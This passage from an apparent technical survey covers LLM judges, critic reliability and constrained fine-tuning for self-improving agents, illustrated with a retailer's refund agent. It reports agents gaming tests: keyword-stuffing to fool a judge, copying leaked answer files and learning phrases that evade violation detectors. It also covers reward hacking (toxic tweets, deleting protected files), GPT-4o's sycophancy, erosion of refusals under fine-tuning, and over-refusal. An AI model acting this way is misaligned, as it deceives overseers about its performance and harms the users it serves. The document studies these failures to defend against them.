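A model may also overlook an error because the error appears in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured the blind spot as

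1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

Tsui measured a blind spot in language models, which correct an error less often in their own response than when the same error comes from the user. For 14 open models not trained for extended reasoning, the average reduction was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake.

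But these errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, where the model reads it as somebody else's. That may help with carelessness, but it adds no information. By reviewing its own work, the refund agent could notice that it was about to pay £45 when the authorised amount was £40, because both figures are in the conversation, but it could not discover an unrecorded delivery.

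### Another model as the judge

A separate judge avoids the problem of an agent reviewing its own work, but the judge has biases too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human experts on web-browsing tasks and found that the judge overestimated the success of nearly every agent.

A wrong critique matters more when software keeps changing an agent to raise the score a judge gives it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems, mainly for reviewing contracts and checking compliance, with one set of tests on code quality. An optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions, and the new version replaced the old one if its measured results were better.

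Some of the judge's errors were plain misjudgements. It scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert scored it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory and crash. One contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The agent correctly reported the term, but the judge marked its answer wrong for not reporting the semicolon.

The optimiser also exploited the judge's bias towards certain keywords by having the agent begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. In early runs, agents also copied the expected answers from saved files they had found. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, whereas the same instructions scored 68.1% without access to the files.

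While trying to improve a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the surrounding software couldn't read, so the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken version until a person noticed.

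Wahi's later design divides the work among several model roles. A critic reads the failures and diagnoses their cause, but may not suggest new wording. An optimiser then drafts a small edit, which an auditor grades against written criteria but cannot change. None of these roles has tools, and a separate coordinator applies edits and runs the tests.

Before the auditor reads an edit, ordinary code limits how many instructions and examples the edit may add or change, searches for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirms that the instructions still produce output in the expected format. The auditor cannot overrule a rejection by these checks. After applying an edit, the coordinator reruns the practice cases and restores the old version if fewer pass. OpenClaw-RL, by contrast, used the judge's votes directly in training.

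In about fifty rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the code checks and the auditor but then made results worse, and one cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The auditor evidently could not predict an edit's effect by reading it. Wahi used only one family of models, and most of the test sets had fewer than twenty cases, so the report is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

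### When users approve of the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

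Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

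The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured user approval, and the update had made the model better at winning approval. A retailer that both trains and tests its refund agent on satisfaction ratings has the same weakness. Delayed evidence, such as a later fraud investigation, would be more informative. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), conceded that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

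OpenAI's account is limited evidence because it is an early assessment by the company responsible and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. People also ran the update, whereas a self-improving agent might have nobody who could say that something seemed wrong. OpenAI responded to the incident by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

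### When the test is wrong

Tests with fixed answers are harder to game, but they can still be wrong. *Agentic Context Engineering* introduced ACE, a method in which an agent builds a written playbook from its experience, and reported a 10.6% gain over strong alternatives on agent benchmarks. Hu (2026), in a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis titled *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, tried ACE on a harder benchmark, Toolathlon. It has 108 tasks across 32 software applications, and a task takes about twenty rounds of tool use on average (*Capable but Unreliable*, 2026). In Hu's tests, agents that kept a playbook did not consistently outperform agents that didn't adapt.

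Hu couldn't tell why from the experiment, so Hu developed an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed. It examined the benchmark's internals and records of the agents' actions. All 74 reports identified problems with the benchmark, and 35 also identified an agent error that the evidence supported. In the other 39 tasks, an agent that treated its failed score as a critique would have been trying to correct an error that the audit could not establish.

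These proportions don't apply to Toolathlon as a whole, because Hu selected tasks with many failures. Suppose ten tasks in a hundred have broken tests that fail every agent. An audit of only the tasks that every agent fails would find broken tests in nearly all of them, even though 90% of the benchmark was sound. Hu's audit also doesn't prove that benchmark problems caused the playbooks to fail.

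A critique can be wrong because the test behind it is wrong. Suppose a retailer shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update one test case. Its refund agent correctly declines a return after 45 days, and the test marks this as a failure. A critic that has to explain the failure may conclude that the agent reads the deadline too strictly. If the agent is then instructed to be flexible about deadlines, it passes the test, so rerunning the test appears to confirm the critique.

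Wahi saw a wrong label lead to a wrong critique in a real system. A data-processing fault had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Faulty checks can also reward failure. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the descriptions of 34 tools from four benchmarks with what their code did, and confirmed that seven were defective. In MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, the agent is told that its change succeeded, but no record changes. The designers disclosed this in their paper, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader checks the agent's request, not whether a record changed. If a retailer's payment tool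 worked this way, a critic could praise the agent for a refund that the customer never received.

A telecoms tool in another benchmark, tau2-bench, is supposed to refuse to add data to a suspended phone line, but the check was disabled in its code. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that reached this defect. The grader rewarded the agent for adding data to suspended lines and failed it once the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions reach the defect, so it may have had little effect on published scores. However, a self-improving agent explores beyond those solutions and could learn to break the rule because the grader rewards it.

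### Accurate feedback on half of the goal

Accurate feedback can still mislead an agent if it covers only part of what matters. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture. In-context reward hacking occurs during use, as an agent repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback while its weights stay the same.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, recount two examples from earlier research by Pan and colleagues. A GPT-4 agent that revised tweets to get more engagement made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files in order to finish a task. They define the problem by comparing the agent's record at step t, written τₜ, with its record at the first step. For a user's instruction u, in-context reward hacking has occurred if

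R_h(u, τₜ) > R_h(u, τ₁) and R_s(u, τₜ) < R_s(u, τ₁),

where R_h is a human rating of helpfulness and R_s is a human rating of safety. The refund agent would meet this definition if it kept redrafting a refusal to raise the predicted satisfaction score and, by the fourth draft, promised money that the policy rules out. The harm would last if the harness then saved that draft as an example of good service, one of the ways in which stored experience misleads agents.

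LCO, short for LLM-based Constraint Optimization, tries to keep the revisions within limits without retraining the model:

1. The model analyses the task and writes three to five specific safety constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". The system adds these to the instruction.
2. The model generates several candidate answers or actions, and the system scores them for safety.
3. The model combines the better candidates and rewrites the worse ones, which gives it more options to choose from.
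4. GPT-4o ranks all the candidates for safety and effectiveness. If every one breaks the constraints, the system stops.

With GPT-4 as the agent, tweets became more toxic over successive revisions in 76.0% of runs without LCO and 36.7% with it. If toxicity fluctuated at random, it would rise in about half of runs. In simulated tool-use tasks, LCO reduced the reward-hacking rate from 22.2% to 7.0%, although a separate comparison in the same paper gives 0.7% for the same model and method.

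Simply instructing GPT-3.5 to put safety ahead of the task matched LCO's 7.0% in the tool-use tasks, did slightly better on toxicity, and produced more helpful behaviour (8.41 against 6.24). LCO was clearly better with GPT-4. With three candidates in the initial set, Wan and colleagues found that LCO increased model calls from 4.6 to 24.4 per task and delay from 2.6 to 9.3 seconds.

Models also did most of the evaluation. GPT-4o selected the agent's actions and GPT-4 judged whether the results were unsafe, so an error that both models tend to make could have improved the figures. A model that writes its own constraints can also leave out an important one. The retailer can at least avoid that risk by supplying its actual refund rules. It could also make the final step an instruction to pass the case to staff whenever no draft complies.

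### Making a critic more dependable

An operator helps a critic most by giving it evidence that the agent didn't have or didn't use. For a missing parcel, that means the courier's record, the current policy and the ledger entry itself, not the payment tool's report that a payment succeeded.

Rewriting the critic's instructions may help less than expected. Wahi tried four revisions of the code-quality judge's scoring guide, and none raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the criteria unchanged. The judge still failed to match nearly half of the reference scores, which were themselves imperfect because a model had produced them for 39 of the 54 collections of code.

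Operators can also test for cheating directly. Wahi adds a case that no honest agent can pass, such as one whose expected answer is absurd. If an agent passes it, the answers have probably leaked. The idea came from an error in a test set, which exposed the agents that were copying saved answers.

Critiques can also be compared with human judgments, but human reviewers sometimes disagree with each other. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A judge that sometimes disagrees with one reviewer is therefore not necessarily wrong.

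A common objection is that outside checks cover only what can be verified. Wahi agrees, and found no fixed rule that could establish whether a judge had ranked a serious defect above a trivial one or recognised a correct explanation in unfamiliar words. In the refund case, the ledger shows how much the agent paid and to which account, but no database can establish whether a refusal was courteous. An agent trained only on what the ledger records might learn to get payments right but neglect how it treats people.

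The retailer could block any payment that contradicts its records, and use a model's opinion only to choose among the remaining responses. This works well for judging courtesy, where a mistake loses the retailer some goodwill. It works less well when a customer claims that an item arrived damaged and sends a blurred photograph of it, because eligibility then depends on the model's opinion of the photograph, and a mistake can lead to an unauthorised refund.

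## How can fine-tuning be held to compliance requirements?

A check that blocks bad payments works only after the agent has tried to make a bad payment. Constrained fine-tuning is meant to make such attempts rarer by building the retailer's rules into training. Training algorithms work with numbers, so the retailer first has to turn each written rule into something a program can count.

### Turning a rule into a number

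For the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, the retailer can define a violation as any case in which the payment tool sends money elsewhere. The detector can be a few lines of code that compare the destination with the order record. Each case has a cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost is the violation rate.

Rules about procedure need a detector that tracks the order of events. *AgentLTL* (2026) turns a procedure into checks on an agent's tool calls: whether the agent called a tool, how many times, and whether it did so before calling another. The retailer could use such a check to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying. *AgentLTL* combines the checks into a compliance score and includes it in the reward for GRPO training. Compliance and correct answers both increased during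 training. But including the score in the reward doesn't set a limit on violations, because an agent can make up for lost compliance points through other parts of the reward.

Such detectors miss some errors. For example, an agent can satisfy the check by looking up the refund policy and then misread it. A cap on unauthorised refunds also doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent rejects. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which deals with models that read both images and text, sets separate limits on harmful answers and refusals. The retailer could similarly add a limit on valid claims that the agent rejects.

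The limit also has to allow for the detector's errors. Suppose the detector catches a share s of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the good cases. If the true violation rate is v, then

measured rate = s·v + f·(1 − v).

If the detector catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.8%, so the retailer should set the limit at 0.8%. If it also flags 0.5% of good cases, the same true rate appears as 1.3%. To estimate the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate, people have to check a sample of cases by hand, including some that the detector passed.

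Some rules allow no violations. Training can't guarantee perfect compliance, because a language model normally gives every next token some probability, however small. For such rules, the retailer still needs code that blocks prohibited actions.

### The constrained objective

Let J_R(θ) be the expected reward of an agent with weights θ, and J_C(θ) its expected cost per case. Let π_θ be the model in training and π_ref the reference model, meaning the earlier version that the retailer approved. Constrained fine-tuning tries to

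maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d and KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ δ.

The first limit, d, caps violations. The second, δ, caps how far the model's probabilities may move from the reference model's.

Training algorithms improve a single quantity, so they can't handle separate limits directly. The Lagrangian method combines everything into one quantity by giving each limit a price, called a multiplier:

L(θ, λ, β) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d) − β(KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − δ), with λ ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0.

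In effect, one player chooses θ to maximize L, while an opponent chooses λ and β to minimize it. If the violation rate is above d, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the rate is below d, the opponent does best by setting λ to zero, which removes the violation term from L. The same goes for β. The first player therefore does best by choosing the θ with the highest reward among those that satisfy both limits.

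In practice, the algorithm takes turns. It first improves θ at the current prices. It then adjusts λ to reduce L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size η in the opposite direction adds η(J_C − d) to λ. Since a price can't be negative, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where J_C is now the measured violation rate. Developers usually handle the other price more simply, by fixing β in advance or, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, adjusting it to keep the KL divergence near a target.

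If the refund agent has a violation rate of 3%, the limit is 1% and η is 10, then λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2. Whether that changes the agent's behaviour depends on what it gains from violations. Suppose that closing a ticket earns 1 point and that 5% of claims are doubtful. Paying a doubtful claim at once always closes the ticket, but half of these payments are unauthorised, which accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the 3% violation rate. Checking the claim first avoids the violation but closes the ticket only 72% of the time. Paying at once therefore earns 1 − λ/2 on average, and checking earns 0.72. Checking becomes the better choice when λ exceeds 0.56, which takes three updates if λ starts at zero.

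The violation rate then falls to 0.5%, all from other kinds of case. Because this is below the limit, the next update lowers λ from 0.60 to 0.55, and paying at once becomes the better choice again. If the agent switched completely each time, training would settle into a cycle of one round at 3% and four rounds at 0.5%. The average over the cycle is exactly 1%, but a retailer deploys only one version, which might be the one at 3%.

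Real training changes behaviour more gradually, and a smaller η reduces the swings, but the problem is general. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Lagrangian method guarantees compliance only on average over training, and that averaging the weights of successive versions of a large model isn't feasible. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final version converges. The limit may also be unachievable, in which case λ keeps rising until the reward hardly matters.

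### What an average can hide

An agent that keeps violations to 1% of cases can still treat some customers badly. If 100 of 10,000 cases end in a violation, the agent meets the limit. But all 100 might involve the same group of 500 customers, such as people whose original card has expired and whose refunds the agent sometimes sends to the wrong account. The violation rate in that group would be 20%.

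The retailer can address this by setting a separate limit for each group, with its own multiplier, but this helps only with groups it has thought of, and the multipliers can interfere with each other. The usual form of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the attempts' scores. If the score already combines the reward with all the penalties, raising one multiplier increases the standard deviation, which reduces the influence of the reward and the other penalties, a problem identified in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026). A stricter limit for one group of customers could therefore weaken the protection of another. The paper's version of GRPO removes this interference, and it kept to the limits better without losing performance in a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

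Other researchers have replaced the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, explained in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), averages only the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's full range of costs with the reference model's, and penalises the new model where severe costs have become more likely. Both are useful if violations differ in severity, since a wrong payment of £5,000 matters more than one of £5. But neither would reveal that violations are concentrated among the 500 customers. If every violation has the same cost, the worst 1% of the 10,000 cases is the same 100 violations whether they fall on one group or on everybody.

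### Safe RLHF

Constrained policy optimisation, which means reinforcement learning with limits on expected cost, is older than today's language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and a second model learns to predict their preferences. In earlier RLHF, people often gave one overall preference. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The algorithm then alternated between improving the language model and updating λ, the weight given to the cost model's score.

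Three rounds of this reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% in a model with seven billion parameters, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a multiplier that changed during training. But the improvement can't all be credited to the constraint, because researchers also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. All the conversations had a single turn, whereas a refund case has many.

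Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe, but they settled for safety on average because reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee the stronger condition. They average scores from a cost model, which are positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so very harmless responses can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4. The retailer avoids this by counting violations as 0 or 1.

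The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. An accuracy of 85% is far too low to enforce a 1% limit. If a detector wrongly flagged 15% of good cases, even a perfect agent would appear to commit violations 15% of the time, and λ would rise indefinitely.

*Safety as a Budget* reports this kind of failure. Constrained GRPO uses a scorer to rank the responses to each prompt, and uses the average score to check whether the model is within the limit. If the scorer adds the same amount to every response's score, the ranking is still correct but the average is wrong. In one experiment, the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The multiplier on refusals climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although a separate judge put unnecessary refusals at only 2%. The rate of harmful answers on new prompts was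 7.6%, barely better than the 8.9% from ordinary GRPO. The paper's remedy is to correct the scorer separately for each use.

Pandit and colleagues found other faults in Safe RLHF's cost model. It reacted to alarming words, and gave a harmfulness score of 0.80 to a response that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. Training on rankings also teaches the model to give the less safe of two safe responses a higher cost. Five responses produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on safety labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

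They also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise J_R(θ) − λ max(0, J_C(θ) − d).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the limit can raise the average reward by at most 1. With λ = 1,000, the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than 0.001 would outweigh any gain in reward, so the best solution has a violation rate of at most 1.1% when the limit is 1%. This guarantee is stronger than one for an average over training rounds, but it assumes that training finds the best solution, and it still applies only to an average over cases, as measured by the cost model. A tight guarantee requires a very large penalty, but Pandit and colleagues used a moderate one in practice. Human evaluators preferred their model's responses to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons.

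Some researchers have extended these ideas to agents. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) minimises the cost of running agents while meeting a user-chosen level of reliability. *CAPO* (2026) rewrites the agent's instructions without changing its weights, focusing on whichever limits the agent currently exceeds.

### Staying close to the approved model

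A limit on KL divergence from the approved model doesn't need a violation detector. If the approved model behaves well in ways nobody thought to list, a new model that stays close to it should mostly do the same, because the limit restricts how much the rate of any particular behaviour can change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies this reasoning to reward hacking, which a small KL divergence keeps rare only if it was already rare in the reference model.

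For a behaviour that occurs with probability q in the reference model and p in the new one, the KL divergence over whole cases must be at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The approved refund agent makes unauthorised refunds in 0.6% of cases. Putting q = 0.006 and p = 0.01 into the formula gives about 0.0011, so keeping the divergence below that guarantees that the new agent stays under 1%. Now suppose lost parcels make up 4% of cases, and training raises the probability that the agent opens the courier's record from 0.15 to 0.69, as in the earlier worked example. The formula gives 0.74 for those cases, or about 0.03 averaged over all cases, which is more than 25 times the permitted divergence. The retailer would therefore have to loosen the limit to get the improvement it wanted, and the limit would then no longer guarantee that violations stay under 1%.

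Theoretical work has found further weaknesses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, which give a few responses enormously inflated scores. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model that has learned to imitate a trusted person. Keeping the trained model close to this reference doesn't guarantee that it will act like the person. In unusual cases, the reference model may give some probability to actions the person would never take, and the trained model can make those actions common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for limiting changes in the situations an agent ends up in, not just in its action probabilities, and finds that this could prevent reward hacking in several simulated environments.

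A single KL limit also treats every token the same. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that a model's safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed these early tokens the most, and after six steps the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

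Their method therefore holds the early tokens more tightly than the rest. It multiplies each token's ordinary training update by

w = 2 / (1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β),

where π_θ and π_ref are the two models' probabilities for that token, and a larger β means a stricter constraint. At the start of training the probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens. If training makes one of these ten times as probable as before, w falls to 0.02 and further learning on it almost stops. After the fifth token β is 0.1, and the same change leaves w at 0.89.

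With this constraint, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also helped with harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to only 3.2%. The constraint reduced task performance only slightly in most tests, although accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

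In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) repeated the harmful-data test on five newer models. After 20 passes through 300 harmful examples, attack success was about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning and between 4% and 14% with Qi and colleagues' constraint. Their own method, which varies the KL penalty with the risk of the training data, kept it between 2% and 9%. A safety signal s between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the penalty, β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s, and the ordinary training loss gets the remaining weight. The signal comes either from a judge or from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations before it answers.

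All of these tests measure refusals of dangerous requests, and a refusal usually shows in the first few words. A refund violation can come later, since the agent might correctly greet the customer, verify their identity and look up the order, then put the wrong account number in a payment call. Protecting the first five tokens of each message wouldn't necessarily prevent that. The retailer would have to find out which tokens matter for its own rules, and the obvious candidates are those that name a tool, an amount or an account.

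### Projecting the update

Projection methods change the weights themselves. *Safe LoRA* (2024) compares a model's weights before and after safety training, and treats the difference as indicating which directions in weight space are related to safety. After an operator trains an adapter, the method computes the part of each layer's update that lies along those directions, called the projection. If a layer's update differs too much from its projection, the method keeps the projection and discards the rest. This requires no further training. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the rest of the update instead of discarding it.

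SaLoRA, a related method, does nearly the reverse by keeping updates out of the directions it identifies as safety-related. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on two models. After training on harmless data, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary adapter training, up from 82% before fine-tuning. When 5% of the training data was harmful, 84% to 88% of attacks still succeeded with SaLoRA, compared with 94% to 96% without it.

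Two nearly opposite methods both reportedly protect safety, so these directions may have little to do with safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They trained each model on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay along the supposed safety directions. The part kept from the mathematics updates improved the model more than random parts of the same size did, but the part kept from the harmful updates also did more harm. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

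Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on data that was 20% harmful and removed the supposed safety directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers some evidence that safety may be put in a separate place by training it there, even if nobody can find it afterwards in a model trained in the usual way. Safety training through an adapter produced changes almost at right angles to the model's main existing directions, with a similarity usually below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 when all the weights were trained. The retailer could try training compliance as its own adapter, but the result doesn't establish that later training on refund cases would leave it intact.

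*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same training data. It also introduces PACT, which applies the KL penalty to only 50 tokens. These are tokens that a safety-trained model uses more than its counterpart without safety training ("cannot" and "but" are among the top ten). The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

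| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues' constraint | Safe LoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics, nothing harmful | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics, 10% harmful | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, 10% harmful | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, 10% harmful | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
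| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics, 10% harmful | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 57.0% | 14.5% |

Safe LoRA worked well for Llama and not at all for Qwen on news topics, and an operator could not have predicted this from the method itself. Qi and colleagues' constraint did much worse here than in Goel and colleagues' tests. It also stopped Qwen from learning mathematics, leaving accuracy at 56.0%, compared with 56.6% before training and 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. An ordinary KL penalty on all tokens gave an attack success rate of 73.0% on the contaminated news data. PACT looks best, but its designers ran the comparison, and Goel and colleagues likewise tested a rival to their own method. Designers may tune their own method more carefully than the others.

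In the first row, ordinary fine-tuning did little damage, which is encouraging for a retailer that can keep its training data clean. That may be hard for a refund agent, which learns from customers, some of whom lie. Projection gives no formal guarantee about behaviour, because it restricts the direction of a weight change and nobody has shown that a given direction corresponds to a given rule.

### Mixing in examples of correct behaviour

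The simplest method is to add examples of correct behaviour to the training data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The attack success rate fell to nearly 0% on requests similar to the added ones. Fewer examples may be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, in which models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of the training data.

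The choice of safety examples matters as well as the number. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared 150 random safety examples with 150 chosen to show clear refusals across many categories of harm. The average harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with the random ones and 1.19 with the selected ones.

The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) varied the proportion of safety data for three models and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. In some cases, adding more safety data even made attacks more successful, possibly because the model had learned the examples too narrowly. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, over-refusal nearly doubled when the developers added many more refusals and the share of general conversation in the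 mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. When they later varied only that share, over-refusal rose and fell without a clear trend (21.2% in one run, 5.4% in another), so the right mixture is hard to predict.

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduces unnecessary refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A model with eight billion weights had refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests worded like attacks, and this fell to between 30% and 51%. But when training used the hardest harmful prompts, attack success on one benchmark rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

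The refund agent also needs contrasting cases. If its added examples show only correct refusals, such as claims for parcels that the customer signed for, it may start to refuse every missing-parcel claim. The retailer could pair each refusal with a similar case in which the courier's record shows no delivery and the agent should pay. The added cases also give some protection against forgetting, which can build up over repeated updates. None of this provides a formal guarantee, because the agent learns the right behaviour from particular cases and that behaviour may not extend to similar ones.

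### When the agent learns to fool the detector

A limit on violations covers only those the detector catches. Suppose the refund agent's 3% violation rate consists of 2.7 percentage points that the detector catches and 0.3 that it misses. If training cuts the measured rate to 1% and the missed violations stay the same, the true rate is 1.3%. But the multiplier penalises only the violations that the detector catches, so the agent can reduce its penalty by replacing them with ones the detector misses. If missed violations rose to 2% while the measured rate stayed at 1%, the true rate would be back at 3%.

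An agent can learn to evade a detector without any intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning also strengthens responses that score well only through the detector's mistakes. A detector that reads the agent's explanations might accept any refund described as "confirmed by the courier", and the agent could learn to write that phrase whether or not it had opened the courier's record. Pandit and colleagues warn that a cost model sensitive to keywords can pass harmful responses that avoid those words. Raising λ doesn't help, since it makes avoiding detection more valuable. A KL penalty slows the change, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the penalty doesn't depend on which of the verifier's judgements are wrong, so it can't steer the model away from those mistakes in particular.

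One option is to make the scorer cautious about unfamiliar responses, where it is most likely to be wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating their reward. Training with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty led to reward hacking, but the pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary, and the trained model performed well even though it had moved far from the reference model. A cost model would instead need a bias towards overestimating violations, and the retailer would then have to correct the model's average cost estimate before using it to update λ.

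Retraining the detector also helps. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round on responses from the latest version of the language model, so the labels covered that version's new behavior. This requires people to label new cases each round, and the agent can still exploit a new mistake in the detector until the next one.

Where records exist, the retailer can compute the cost from the payment ledger and the courier's data, which the agent can read but not edit, instead of using a learned detector. For damage claims that rest on a photograph, the retailer would need people to check a random sample of the claims the agent approved, including those the detector passed, to estimate the true violation rate.

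## Does safe behaviour survive when an agent learns from its own experience?

Constrained fine-tuning protects only the behaviour that someone has thought to measure. An agent that learns from ordinary, successful work can lose safe behaviours that nobody was measuring, such as refusing to write malware. Researchers saw this in ordinary fine-tuning before they looked for it in self-improving agents.

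### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can lose some of its safety training when developers fine-tune it on entirely harmless data, as Shao and colleagues recount.

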